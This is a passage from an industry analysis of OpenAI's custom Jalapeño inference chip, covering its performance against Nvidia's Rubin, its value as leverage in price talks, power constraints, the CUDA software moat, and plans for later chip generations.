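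It isn't clear whether the exclusivity covers the whole campus or only the first 5 gigawatts. Even 5 gigawatts is almost four times the Jalapeño capacity that Broadcom expects OpenAI to deploy in 2027. The exclusivity presumably doesn't extend to SB Energy's other sites, since OpenAI is talking to the company about using Jalapeño in Texas.

The two kinds of chip also suit different work. By the earlier estimates for DeepSeek R1, 1.3 gigawatts of Jalapeño would match only about 0.75 gigawatts of Vera Rubin when both are fully loaded. If every user got 350 tokens a second, the same Jalapeño chips would match 3 to 5 gigawatts of Rubin. Rubin used multi-token prediction in those results and Jalapeño did not. OpenAI therefore has a good reason to keep buying Rubin for batch jobs, even if it could get as many Jalapeño chips as it wanted. Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, says the company aims to match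 each workload to "the strongest system at the right economics".

### Bargaining power or just more capacity?

Friar also values the chip as leverage. She argues that a credible choice of suppliers helps OpenAI keep prices in check as the market changes. Tan went further, telling Axios in June that a company in OpenAI's position "cannot, should not" depend on another firm's GPU for something so important.

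OpenAI could save a lot of money even if it never replaced an Nvidia GPU, because it only has to persuade Nvidia that it could buy less to win a discount. Suppose Nvidia's hardware accounts for $25 billion of the cost of a gigawatt, and OpenAI buys 5 gigawatts. A 5% discount on that hardware would save OpenAI about $6 billion, nearly half of what Broadcom would earn from the 2027 deployment.

That is hard to do while AI chips are scarce. If Nvidia can sell every GPU it makes to someone else at full price, it loses nothing when OpenAI threatens to buy fewer. Nvidia's offer in Ohio fits this view, since the known terms involve financing and investment, not a lower price. The prices are secret, though, so Nvidia may also have given OpenAI a discount.

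The direct saving is easier to estimate, and it depends on which Nvidia chip OpenAI would otherwise buy. According to Millward, Tan said Jalapeño can run frontier models at half the cost of a GPU. This is plausible if the GPU is a GB200, because Jalapeño's tokens cost about as much as Rubin's, which are a third to two thirds cheaper than the GB200's. Jalapeño offered almost no saving over Rubin in August, when it did not yet use multi-token prediction.

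Broadcom's margin is lower than Nvidia's and seems to be especially low on custom accelerators. Growing sales of these chips reduced the company's overall gross margin, and Tan told analysts to stop focusing on that figure. But OpenAI now depends on Broadcom for chip layout, networking and perhaps financing, and replacing it mid-project would be very difficult.

A more sceptical view is that Jalapeño only adds to a supply that is too small. Richard Ho of OpenAI told Axios in August that "we're going to need a lot of compute". Friar expects cheaper AI to increase consumption, which she calls the Jevons paradox. If OpenAI uses every chip it can get, Nvidia loses no sales to Jalapeño.

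Whether that holds depends on what OpenAI runs out of first. If it has power and buildings to spare but too few chips, every Jalapeño adds capacity. If it has too little power, as Shan and colleagues believe, any power used for Jalapeño is unavailable for Nvidia's chips. For example, the 300 megawatts at the planned building in Texas could instead power about 88,000 Rubin GPUs. OpenAI would then not buy those GPUs, though Nvidia would probably still sell them to another company.

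The chip could hurt Nvidia more by showing other companies that AI can help them move their software to other chips. Many companies stay with Nvidia because they have years of software written for CUDA, its programming platform, and rewriting it for another chip used to take too long. Codex got three unfamiliar models running well on Jalapeño within two months, and Shan and colleagues conclude that this "CUDA moat" is "potentially dead", which is too strong a conclusion to draw from one company. OpenAI designed the chip, wrote the programming language and had its best models available for the job. A bank or a small cloud company would have none of these advantages, although it could rent a good coding model. OpenAI also hasn't tried to replace Nvidia's training software.

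### Selling the chip, and its successors

OpenAI slightly softened its position on outside sales in September. Roach (2026) reports in *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use* that the company did not rule out a wider rollout but expected to have its "hands full" with Jalapeño for "a good long time". Given the production schedule, a sale before 2028 seems unlikely.

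The hardware would not prevent OpenAI from selling Jalapeño to outside buyers. The chip runs other companies' models well, and Shan and colleagues describe it as a general inference chip, though Tan describes it as tuned to OpenAI's own workloads. Buyers would need documentation, support and tools that don't require 3,000-line kernels, and OpenAI would have to keep the software compatible for years. It can avoid this work by selling tokens through its API, because API customers don't have to program the chip.

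Broadcom said in September that OpenAI was preparing to tape out its second-generation chip, the last design step before manufacture, while engineers worked on concepts for a third. Neither company has published specifications. Jalapeño is due to reach its highest planned output at the end of 2027, about two years after its tape-out. If the second chip tapes out around the end of 2026 and takes as long, it will reach large volumes in late 2028. Jalapeño would then have to supply a good part of the 5 gigawatts that Broadcom expects after 2027. The second chip may well take less time because the team has more experience.

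Samsung may manufacture one of the later chips. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says its next-generation processors could be made at Samsung* quotes Harrison Kim, the head of OpenAI Korea, on "joint production and research" with Samsung on next-generation chips. OpenAI didn't say which chip this meant. It is more likely to be a new design than Jalapeño, because moving a finished chip from TSMC to Samsung would require a new physical layout and another round of testing. A second manufacturer would give OpenAI more supply and some bargaining power over TSMC.

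OpenAI told Axios in June that it was also considering its own chips for training, but it has not announced one. The third generation was still a concept in September 2026. Even if it could train models, it would need more than three years from that stage to reach large volumes at Jalapeño's pace. OpenAI will therefore have to keep buying or renting its training hardware from Nvidia or another supplier until about 2030.
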